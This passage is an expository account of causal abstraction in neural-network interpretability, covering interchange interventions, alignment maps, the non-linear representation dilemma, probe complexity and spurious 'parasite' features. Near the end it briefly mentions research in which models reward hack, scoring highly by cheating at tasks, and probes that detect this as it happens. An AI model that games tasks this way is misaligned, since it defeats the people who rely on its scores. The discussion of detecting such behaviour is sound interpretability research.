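They also hand-build a small network that gives the same answers. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit, Y. The table lists each unit's weighted total, which shows its weights, and the part of the circuit it corresponds to.

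| Unit | Total, before negatives become zero | Part of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | x₁ − x₂ | B₁, with H₂ |
| H₂ | x₂ − x₁ | B₁, with H₁ |
| H₃ | x₃ − x₄ | B₂, with H₄ |
| H₄ | x₄ − x₃ | B₂, with H₃ |
| K₁ | H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄ | None |
| K₂ | H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂ | None |
| K₃ | H₁ + H₂ | None |
| K₄ | H₃ + H₄ | None |
| Y | K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄ | C |

(The paper prints the last two weights of Y without their minus signs, but the network fails when both pairs differ unless they are negative.)

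If x₁ and x₂ are equal, H₁ and H₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1 and the other is 0. We therefore read B₁ as 1 when H₁ and H₂ are equal and 0 when they differ, and we read B₂ off H₃ and H₄ the same way. The output Y is 0.01 when exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so Y = 0 stands for C = 1. The units K₁ to K₄ are intermediate steps that the circuit leaves out.

This grouping gives the right values on every normal run, but that doesn't show that the network uses them. A pair of units might compute whether the first two inputs are equal without affecting anything else in the network. To rule this out, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy part of its state from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare its output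 with the network's.

Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 0, 0, 0, and we copy only B₁ from the source. In the network, this means copying H₁ and H₂.

| Run | B₁, B₂ | C | H₁ to H₄ | K₁ to K₄ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

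Neither normal run outputs 1, but after the swap both the circuit and the network do. This answer is wrong for the base input, but it is the one the algorithm predicts for the swap.

We can write the general condition as an equation. Let L be the network and H the algorithm, let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions. Then, for every intervention i that ω covers,

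τ(the result of running L with i) = the result of running H with ω(i).

If each variable of the algorithm also has its own, non-overlapping set of units, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) work through a larger version of the example, in which the objects are triangles, squares and pentagons, each represented by a pair of numbers. The 81 possible inputs give 531,441 ways to choose a base input, a source for B₁ and a source for B₂. Their network, also built by hand, agrees with the algorithm on every one of these choices.

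A trained network rarely matches the algorithm on every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the measure is the network's ordinary accuracy.

### Re-describing a layer

Training seldom gives each variable its own set of units. Suppose one unit holds the sum of B₁ and B₂, and another holds B₁ minus B₂. We can't read B₁ from either unit alone, but it is half the sum of the two activations, and B₂ is half their difference. If both variables are 1, the activations are 2 and 0. To change B₁ to 0 without changing B₂, we have to change both activations, to 1 and −1.

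To make such changes systematically, we use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To intervene, we apply the map to the base and source activations, copy the relevant numbers from the source list into the base list, and apply the inverse map to turn the mixed list back into activations. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

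In an earlier experiment that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network on the pairs task but couldn't match the algorithm's variables to separate sets of units. They succeeded after applying a rotation, a simple kind of alignment map, to a hidden layer's activations.

Researchers usually find these maps by training them. In a method called distributed alignment search, they decide in advance which of the new numbers will stand for which variable. They then adjust the map, but not the network, until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Because the training score depends only on these final answers, it would not show whether the map itself was performing part of the algorithm's computation.

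### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if an alignment map can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that a map with perfect accuracy then exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we could list all finite texts or all images of a given size.
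- No layer ever gives two different inputs the same activations.
- For each layer and each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

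"Any algorithm" means any algorithm that solves the same task, since the network and the algorithm must give the same outputs when nobody intervenes. So the theorem is closer to Putnam's more limited result, that a system implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs, than to his claim about rocks. It also covers only interventions that swap in values some input could produce, possibly combined with earlier swaps.

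The conditions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct when its weights are random, if the weights and activations have unlimited precision. Language models with very large vocabularies might break the third condition, because there could be words that no activations would produce, but this seems to be rare.

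The pairs task shows how the proof works. Suppose a network has learned the task, and its hidden layer of three units has different activations for each of the 16 possible inputs. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading A₁ to A₄ as a binary number, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13 and 1, 0, 0, 0 is 8. We then choose a function that maps the activations for input 13 to (13, 13, 13), those for input 8 to (8, 8, 8), and so on. The first number stands for B₁, the second for B₂, and the third is unused. Each number identifies the whole input, so we can work out B₁ from the first number by making the comparison ourselves.

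We repeat the earlier swap, with 13 as the base and 8 as the source for B₁. The mixed list is (8, 13, 13). Input 8 has B₁ = 0 and input 13 has B₂ = 0, so the algorithm's answer is 1. No input produces this list on a normal run, so we can have the inverse map turn it into unused activations that make the later layers answer 1. We do the same for the other 4,079 mixed lists.

We can't run out of unused activations. By the third condition, each answer has at least one setting that produces it, and a small enough change to that setting leaves the answer the same. Each answer therefore has a region of suitable settings, which contains more points than any list could include. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction in each layer and uses the spare numbers to carry forward information about earlier variables.

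This closely resembles Chalmers's input memory, since a layer that never merges two inputs is a record of its input. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts blocked that construction but doesn't block this one, because the separate parts are now numbers in a description we chose, and changing one of them can change every activation in the layer. Requiring each variable to have its own physical units would block this construction too, but it would also exclude the network that stores B₁ and B₂ as a sum and a difference.

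When we make a swap, our map also does the last step of the algorithm, because we compare B₁ with B₂ when we decide what to do with each mixed list. The network never makes this comparison after the swap. Its later layers only have to turn the activations we chose into the answer we wanted.

The proof also relies on unlimited precision, as some of the earlier triviality arguments did. A 32-bit number has at most about 4.3 billion values, far fewer than the number of possible ten-word sentences, so on a real computer a single number could not identify every input to a language model. A block of numbers might be enough, but the theorem includes no limit on how large the map must be and no method for finding it.

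### Equality with a trained and an untrained network

To see whether such maps can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on a harder version of the pairs task, in which each object is a list of four numbers. The network gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. They then tried to align it with three algorithms:

- one that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results;
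- one that stores only the result for the left-hand pair and does everything else in a single step;
- one that merely copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step.

For each algorithm, they compared three kinds of alignment map. With the simplest, they left the activations unchanged and searched for suitable individual units. A linear map could rotate or reflect the space of activations. The most flexible map was non-linear and used a reversible neural network with ten layers. They trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

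Individual units generally gave the worst results. With linear maps, accuracy for the two algorithms that compare pairs fell substantially in the third layer. Someone who used only linear maps might conclude that by then the network no longer stored the separate comparisons, only the answer. But with the non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion about where the network stores its comparisons therefore depended on which maps the researchers allowed.

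The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, about as good as guessing. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network was losing information about the first object. They ran it on 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. But inputs with the same answer had become very hard to tell apart. In the third layer, the closest pair with the same answer was only about 0.0003 apart on average, while the closest pair with different answers was about 0.09 apart.

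They also trained a map on only 1,000 swaps, and it reached over 99% accuracy on those same swaps. With the full 1.28 million, accuracy didn't rise above 55% even on the training data. They attribute this failure to the reversible network being too small to fit the extremely complicated function that the proof describes. This explanation fits the evidence well, though a larger map that succeeded would confirm it.

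In their most striking result, Sutter and colleagues used the most complex map to align the two-comparison algorithm with the first hidden layer of networks that had random weights and had not learned the task. The alignment was over 80% accurate. The theorem doesn't predict this, because it assumes a network that solves the task. But every trial included a swap, during which the map could compute the comparisons from the information about the objects in the activations, then produce new activations that the random later layers happened to turn into the right answer.

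Simpler maps did worse on the untrained network and gradually improved as the network trained. Training therefore changed how the network encoded the comparisons, but the most complex map was too powerful to show this change clearly.

### Who gave the mango to whom?

The same thing happened with language models. In the indirect object identification task, a text introduces two people and then says that one gave something to the other, stopping before the recipient's name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana".

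The algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. If the names are A and B, and A is the giver, the order is ABAB and the answer is B. If B is the giver, the order is ABBA and the answer is A. Copying this variable from a text with the other order should switch the answer.

They tested models from the Pythia family, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map applied to the middle layer, the algorithm could be aligned with models of every size, including the 31-million and 70-million models that never learned the task.

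The alignment was perfect for models of every size at random initialisation, but after training it was less accurate for the two smallest. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' activations may bunch together in a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for a map to extract the relevant information.

They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect accuracy at every stage, even when the model's weights were still random. A four-layer map did nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000, perhaps because the model was then mostly predicting common words and ignoring the context. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy later in training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step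 with the model's own performance.

If perfect interchange intervention accuracy were enough to show that a model keeps track of who is giving something to whom, the untrained models would have kept track of this before any training. They had a record of the words, which contained enough information to work out the order of the names, but something else had to work it out, as with Flint's image recorder.

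### Is implementation without limits still worth having?

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is "vacuous" unless we make assumptions about how networks encode information. They argue that if we limit the maps we allow, we may miss variables that a network really uses, but without a limit we can find almost any variables we look for. They know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they advise researchers to decide case by case.

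Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and see it as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments. But they are inclined to keep causal abstraction, with no limit on the maps, as a minimal definition of implementation. They deny only that every implementation explains what a system does.

Their own example of an implementation that seems to explain nothing is another circuit for the pairs task. Gate D₁ compares A₁ with A₂, as B₁ did. Gate D₂ computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies D₂. D₁ has no effect on the answer, and no gate compares just A₃ with A₄, so we can call this the shortcut circuit.

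There is still an invertible translation into the original circuit. We take B₁ to be D₁, and B₂ to be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ. This gives the right values for every input. The difficulty comes when we intervene. Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 1 and we want to set B₁ to 0. In the original circuit, B₂ stays at 0 and the answer changes to 1.

| What we do to the shortcut circuit | D₁ | D₂ | C | B₁, B₂ after translation |
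|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Set D₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Set D₁ to 0 and make D₂ output 1 if A₃ and A₄ differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

Setting D₁ alone leaves the answer unchanged and disturbs B₂. To get the right result, we also have to replace D₂'s rule with one that depends only on the second pair. If B₂ is already fixed, we need a different rule, which doesn't depend on the inputs. With the right replacements, the shortcut circuit responds exactly as the original does to every intervention on B₁ and B₂.

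Geiger and colleagues defend calling this implementation by appealing to the interventionist view of causal explanation, on which explaining something means being able to say what would happen if things were different. With an alignment map, we can answer every such question that arises from the algorithm. We can also change one variable while leaving the others alone, and apply changes to different variables in either order. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to results that people usually welcome, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Those results also infer internal structure from successful behaviour without restricting the mapping that reveals it. On this reading, the proof shows how to control a network using any algorithm we choose.

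The control is real but limited. The theorem covers only interventions that use values from other runs, so the map need not predict what would happen if we changed an activation slightly. In the untrained language models, we get "Juana" after a swap by choosing activations that lead to "Juana", and we could do that without mentioning the order of the names. So the algorithm describes how we choose our interventions at least as much as it describes the model.

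The shortcut circuit is a warning for a theory of knowledge. Suppose all 16 inputs are equally likely. Neither D₁ nor D₂ alone has any mutual information with whether A₃ equals A₄. Together they determine it, just as the key and ciphertext of a one-time pad together determine the message, but no gate in the circuit reads both. In the original circuit, gate C has a wire that carries the full bit for whether A₃ equals A₄. Both circuits implement the same algorithm by the minimal definition, but only the original contains a result about the second pair that a later part can read directly.

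### A map that exists and a map someone can find

One could try to save the stronger notion of implementation by counting only maps that someone can learn. Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the maps can be learned. The map in their proof needs perfect information about the network and its hidden states, and they call it a form of "extreme overfitting". Geiger and colleagues also emphasise how hard the maps were to find. They write that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them, but this was true only for the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms, the reversible networks learned maps that worked on swaps they had not been trained on.

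Learnability therefore separates some algorithms from others, but in these experiments it didn't separate trained networks from untrained ones. In a stricter test, where none of the names in the test texts had appeared in the training texts, the maps for the language models failed. So a map may depend on details of its training examples even if it performs very well on new examples of the same kind.

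Unlimited maps also make it hard to say that a network is wrong. Suppose a network usually follows the pairs algorithm but treats one particular pair of different objects as equal. Strictly speaking, it implements a different algorithm with that exception built in, and by that standard it has made no mistake, even though we would like to say that it misrepresents the pair. Similarly, a robot vacuum that classified a sleeping person as a sofa would be correctly applying a category that includes both sofas and that person.

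Geiger and colleagues suggest that the ordinary algorithm may still give the better explanation, because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error to correct. Both reasons go beyond the minimal definition. They also point out that researchers usually want to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training, rather than explain a fixed set of its current answers, and a map that bears little relation to how the network works is unlikely to help with that.

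## Does limiting the mapping to simple ones solve the problem for networks?

If any alignment map is allowed, the map itself can carry out the algorithm that researchers hope to find in a network. The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Researchers who use probes to study networks tried much the same remedy several years earlier but never agreed on how simple a probe had to be.

### How complex may a probe be?

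A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations of another network, which stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as a prominent method with several known weaknesses. One is that the probe may itself learn the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

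They measured this with ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also devised a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If "cat" is assigned "adverb", every "cat" in the text counts as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

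| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real labels, but it was far better at memorising. Comparing selectivity can also change the conclusion about where a network stores something. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate only because it makes words easier to identify.

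Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured a probe's effort in bits. Suppose one person has the labels and another has only the activations. The first person can send a probe, followed by whatever corrections the second needs to recover every label. The total length of the message is

bits to describe the probe − Σ log₂ p(correct label),

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers got 97.5% of the real labels and 91.9% of the random ones. The messages differed much more, at 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe did better on the random labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the real labels still needed the shorter message.

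Neither method settled how complex a probe may be. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is one that only memorises, because a word always has the same label in a control task, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe predicted 74.48% of the random labels correctly, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the researchers' other experiments suggested the opposite. They came to doubt that activations contain no information about random labels. The doubt seems justified, since activations that identify a word also determine any label assigned to it.

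Description length removes the need to choose a probe's size in advance, but it doesn't set a limit, in kilobits, above which a probe is too complex. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats accuracy and complexity as two goals to trade off, with no single correct balance. Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

### The case for linear maps

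Many researchers avoid choosing a level of complexity by allowing only linear maps. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores features as directions in the space of its activations. If so, we can read a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations. Each unit in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations, so it can use the feature directly.

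The restriction also limits what a map can work out by itself. Suppose a layer only stores two inputs, each 0 or 1, and we want to read off whether they are equal. For any weighted sum f,

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0).

The sum therefore can't be higher for both equal pairs than for both unequal ones. If a linear map can read equality from a later layer, the network must have done part of the computation.

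Considerable evidence supports linear features. The linear probe of ELMo was almost as accurate as the larger ones, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites many other studies. Makelov, Lange and Nanda also found a direction in the language model GPT-2 Small that encodes the order of the names in the indirect object task, where the model has to identify who received something. Swapping activations along this direction changed the model's answer in 74.8% of cases.

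But some features don't fit a linear map. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly and on language models that use trigonometry to add. Its own example is Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Rotations, the usual kind of linear map, had failed to find a variable in the model for carrying the one. The model may not add by carrying, or it may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Limiting the mapping to linear ones can therefore miss variables that a network uses. The limit would still be useful if it reliably excluded variables that the network doesn't use.

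### The dispute over inactive directions

Makelov and colleagues argued that limiting the mapping to simple ones doesn't solve the problem. They built a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is the third activation plus twice the second. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so its direction is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so its direction is dormant. The third passes the input to the output.

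We can also describe the first two activations by their sum and their difference. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, we copy only the sum from the source. The base activations have a sum of 1 and a difference of 1. Changing the sum to 5 and keeping the difference makes the first two activations 3 and 2. The third is still 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the source's answer, even though the swap didn't change the third unit, which normally carries it.

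Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They took a block of 3,072 units that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and trained a direction in it for the order of the names. The model combines these units into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the block are disconnected. The table compares this direction with the successful one, which lies in the residual stream (the running total to which every part of the model adds its output).

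| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average. The first row is good evidence for Makelov and colleagues' interpretation. If the block normally passed information about the order of the names to the rest of the model, swapping all of its activations should have had at least some of the effect of swapping along one direction.

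Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They argue that inputs determine how activations vary, and that a faithful representation can include directions that later layers ignore. They also regard an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, since they had seen about 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal. If three parts each shifted the preference by half, together they would change the answer.

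Wu and colleagues add that removing the disconnected part would discredit even the third unit of the small network. They calculate that a swap along what remains of its direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, not to 5. But they leave the remaining direction shorter than unit length, which weakens the swap. At unit length, the output reaches 5 for both the third unit and the suspect direction, so the test doesn't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles.

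In their other experiment, on factual recall, they trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer, and argue that researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones. On this view, high accuracy on new examples is still a reasonable safeguard for linear maps.

### A unit that registers gender

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a case in which that safeguard is not enough. Suppose a language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", and one direction in some layer controls the number of the verb. If we add a unit to that layer with an activation of −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but no outgoing weights, the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every text.

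Let g be the activation of the new unit and n the position along the number direction. The network uses a plural verb whenever n is above zero. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are both singular, so suppose n = −0.5 for each. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces g and n with their sum and their difference, apart from a change of scale. We use the first phrase as the base and the second as the source, and copy only the sum from the source to the base.

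| Run | g | n | g + n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: the man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Source: the woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Base with the sum from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The model's gender unit has no outgoing connections. Gender now seems to control the verb only because the map kept n − g fixed as g rose, which raised n too.

With a rotation, n can change by at most half the difference in g. If the gender unit took the values −0.1 and 0.1, n could change by at most 0.1, which is too little to bring it from −0.5 to zero. Other linear maps can change n by more than the difference in g. For instance, we could describe the pair as g and n − 10g. Copying g from the woman then raises g by 0.2, so n must rise by 2, from −0.5 to 1.5, to keep n − 10g fixed.

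In general, the trick needs two directions. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature, so that every input with the feature lies above a positive threshold δ_disc along it and every input without the feature lies below −δ_disc. A steering direction controls the output, which takes one value when the position along it is above δ_steer and the other when it is below −δ_steer. A parasite feature arises when an alignment map uses a discriminative direction to push a network along a causally independent steering direction.

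Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two directions aren't parallel and

ε_gap/ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc).

Here ε_gap is the smallest distance between any input's position and a steering threshold, ε_max is the largest distance from zero along the steering direction, and ε_spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between inputs of the same class. The map has to amplify the difference between classes enough to change the output, but not so much that differences within a class change it too. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions, since a rotation can't amplify anything.

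The proof shows that a swap between two inputs of the same class leaves the output unchanged. This matches the algorithm's prediction only if the network's normal output does too. An algorithm that gives feminine subjects plural verbs predicts "are" after "The woman next to the counter", but an ordinary model writes "is". We could therefore rule out the algorithm in the gender example just by running the model, but this check doesn't help when the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions.

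### Agreement and addition in real models

This can happen without adding a unit. In Pythia 1B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb. They used 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 new ones for testing. They compared rotations with a slightly larger class of maps, which rotate all the activations and then apply another linear change to just two of the resulting numbers. The rotations had some effect, but the larger class had a strong effect in many layers.

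Two other models gave mixed results. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best map with the extra linear step made the target verb about 17 times more likely relative to the alternative, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, with a factor of about 13 against 12. The researchers leave open whether these rotations had also found parasite features.

To see what a map in Pythia was doing, researchers set its two special numbers to many values and recorded the verbs that followed. In the resulting plot, masculine and feminine subjects lay apart along one diagonal, and the regions for singular and plural verbs along the other. When the researchers trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement, singular subjects were already in the singular region and plural subjects in the plural region.

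Addition is a more worrying case because a model could plausibly add by carrying the one. Llama 3.1 8B correctly gives 91 for 27 + 64, which involves a carry. If we copy in the carry variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should fall to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but maps with the extra linear step could, including on new sums. Someone who looked only at their accuracy would have concluded that the model carries the one.

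Two further experiments count against that conclusion. In the first, Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore performs almost as well without these dimensions, although it might be compensating for their loss.

In the second, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. These maps were all at least 96.6% accurate. No sensible method of addition subtracts 3 when there is nothing to carry, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the carry to add 10. These results don't rule out a carry variable, since the model might store one non-linearly.

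The same kind of map worked in a sentiment task, where Llama had to judge a sentence such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The answer should depend on the adjectives, but the researchers made it depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. On sentences with new words, swapping the topic made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

These results revive Makelov and colleagues' worry in a form that avoids much of Wu and colleagues' reply. The maps worked on new examples, and those for addition had high accuracy. The objection also no longer depends on disconnected or dormant directions. The model may use the discriminative direction for something else, and the steering direction may be active when the model runs normally. The feature is spurious because the model doesn't use the discriminative direction to set the steering direction.

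Someone still has to decide which directions are causally independent. Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't formally define causal independence, but they think either of two conditions is generally enough. Either the features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are in English, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect how the steering direction works. For an unfamiliar feature, we might not know whether either condition holds.

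### Attempts to certify a mapping

Other researchers have tried to improve the test. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems with explanations that experts already accept. The systems include a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, they wrote a correct mapping and some deliberately faulty ones, then checked whether more than thirty measures could distinguish the correct mapping from the faulty ones.

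A new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, is the average disagreement between what the explanation predicts after an intervention and what the system does. It includes interventions on parts the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference if the explanation is right. In six tests with subtle faults, interchange intervention accuracy detected two and the new measure detected all six. Without the interventions on omitted parts, the new measure detected four.

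About 30 interventions were often enough to detect an error, but rare errors take more. In one test, an explanation of a small transformer was wrong only when the first item in a list was the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect this error grew in proportion to the length of the list.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure evaluates whatever mapping it is given and doesn't by itself prevent gerrymandered ones. They reduce the risk by giving each variable of the explanation its own set of low-level variables. This rule would exclude the 45-degree map if applied to a network's original units, but it would also exclude the mapping for the earlier network that stored two comparisons as a sum and a difference. If the layer were re-described first, the rule would allow the 45-degree map, because g + n would count as a single variable.

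Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study which re-descriptions preserve a correct mapping. They assume that each concept has its own block of numbers. They prove that re-describing each block separately, in any invertible way, and then reordering the numbers preserves every mapping built on those blocks. Any other re-description breaks at least one such mapping.

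For example, suppose two one-bit blocks hold X₁ and X₂, and we replace X₁ with a bit Y₁ that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ. Setting X₁ to 0 now means making Y₁ equal to X₂, so the intervention no longer sets one block to a fixed value. We also need to read both blocks to recover X₁.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small networks trained on artificial data. They translated changes to a concept from one network into four others with little error. They excluded six more networks that hadn't reconstructed the data accurately enough. The theorem assumes that the blocks and the correct mapping are already known, but finding them is most of the problem for a real language model. Zaghw and colleagues say that they don't show how to learn either from data.

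### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Limiting the mapping to simple ones isn't enough. A 45-degree rotation is about the simplest mapping that doesn't use individual units, and it can still make gender appear to control a verb. Some philosophers of computation have proposed identifying genuine mappings by their short descriptions, but that test wouldn't exclude the rotation either.

The mapping also doesn't need to be simple. A network may use a variable that it stores in a form no linear map can isolate. The theorem on blocks also suggests this, since it permits an arbitrarily complicated re-description within a block but doesn't permit replacing one bit with a comparison of two.

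Limiting a map's complexity still helps prevent the map from computing the answer itself. But it does little to rule out a map that does almost no computation and connects two directions the network keeps separate. Detecting such a map requires experiments on the network's normal operation, such as removing the directions to see whether performance falls, and attempts to make the same variable control something absurd.

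## When is it justified to say that a network knows something?

Researchers often say that a network knows something because a mapping can read it from the network's activations. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at a task. Probes that read this signal can catch cheating as it happens, which is useful whatever the signal means. But the signal might track something that usually goes with cheating, such as a task that is too hard to do honestly. To say that the model knows it is cheating, we need evidence that the signal stands for cheating and that the model uses the signal.

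### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023. As Geiger and colleagues, who include Harding, summarise them, a state of a system represents a property in the context of a task if:

- the state carries information about the property,
- the system uses this information to perform the task, and
- the state can misrepresent the property.

One network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. The activations therefore carry information about the board. When the researchers altered the activations to match a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that position, which is evidence that the network uses this information.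 The network would be making an error if it lost track of a disc and then predicted a move that would be legal only if the disc weren't there.

The third criterion conflicts with the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information. For Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which rules out mistakes. Mutual information doesn't require every record to be true, so the clerk who writes down one coin toss in ten wrongly still has 0.53 bits of information about each toss.

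*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the criteria should not include the possibility of error, because representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Even if that is right for representation, claims about knowledge need this third criterion. Nobody can know a falsehood, so "the model knows this statement is false" implies that the model has got something right. That claim is uninformative if we would have called the model's state correct whatever the facts were.

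The same paper objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. But whether a model uses the truth or falsity of a statement often depends on the task. It might use the fact that a statement is false when writing a fact-check, but ignore that fact when playing a character who believes the statement. Someone who claims that the model knows the statement is false should be able to say which of these tasks the knowledge affects.

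### What a contrived mapping can satisfy

The network that judges whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation is a good test case. The table compares two units from the hand-built version with the contrived map from the 2025 theorem. That map uses each input's own number to represent whether the faces match.

| Criterion | H₃ and H₄ in the hand-built network | The number in the contrived map |
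|---|---|---|
| Information | The units are equal exactly when the faces match | The number identifies the whole input, which settles whether the faces match |
| Use | The next layer adds the units and compares the total with the one for the shapes | Swapping the number changes the answer as the algorithm predicts |
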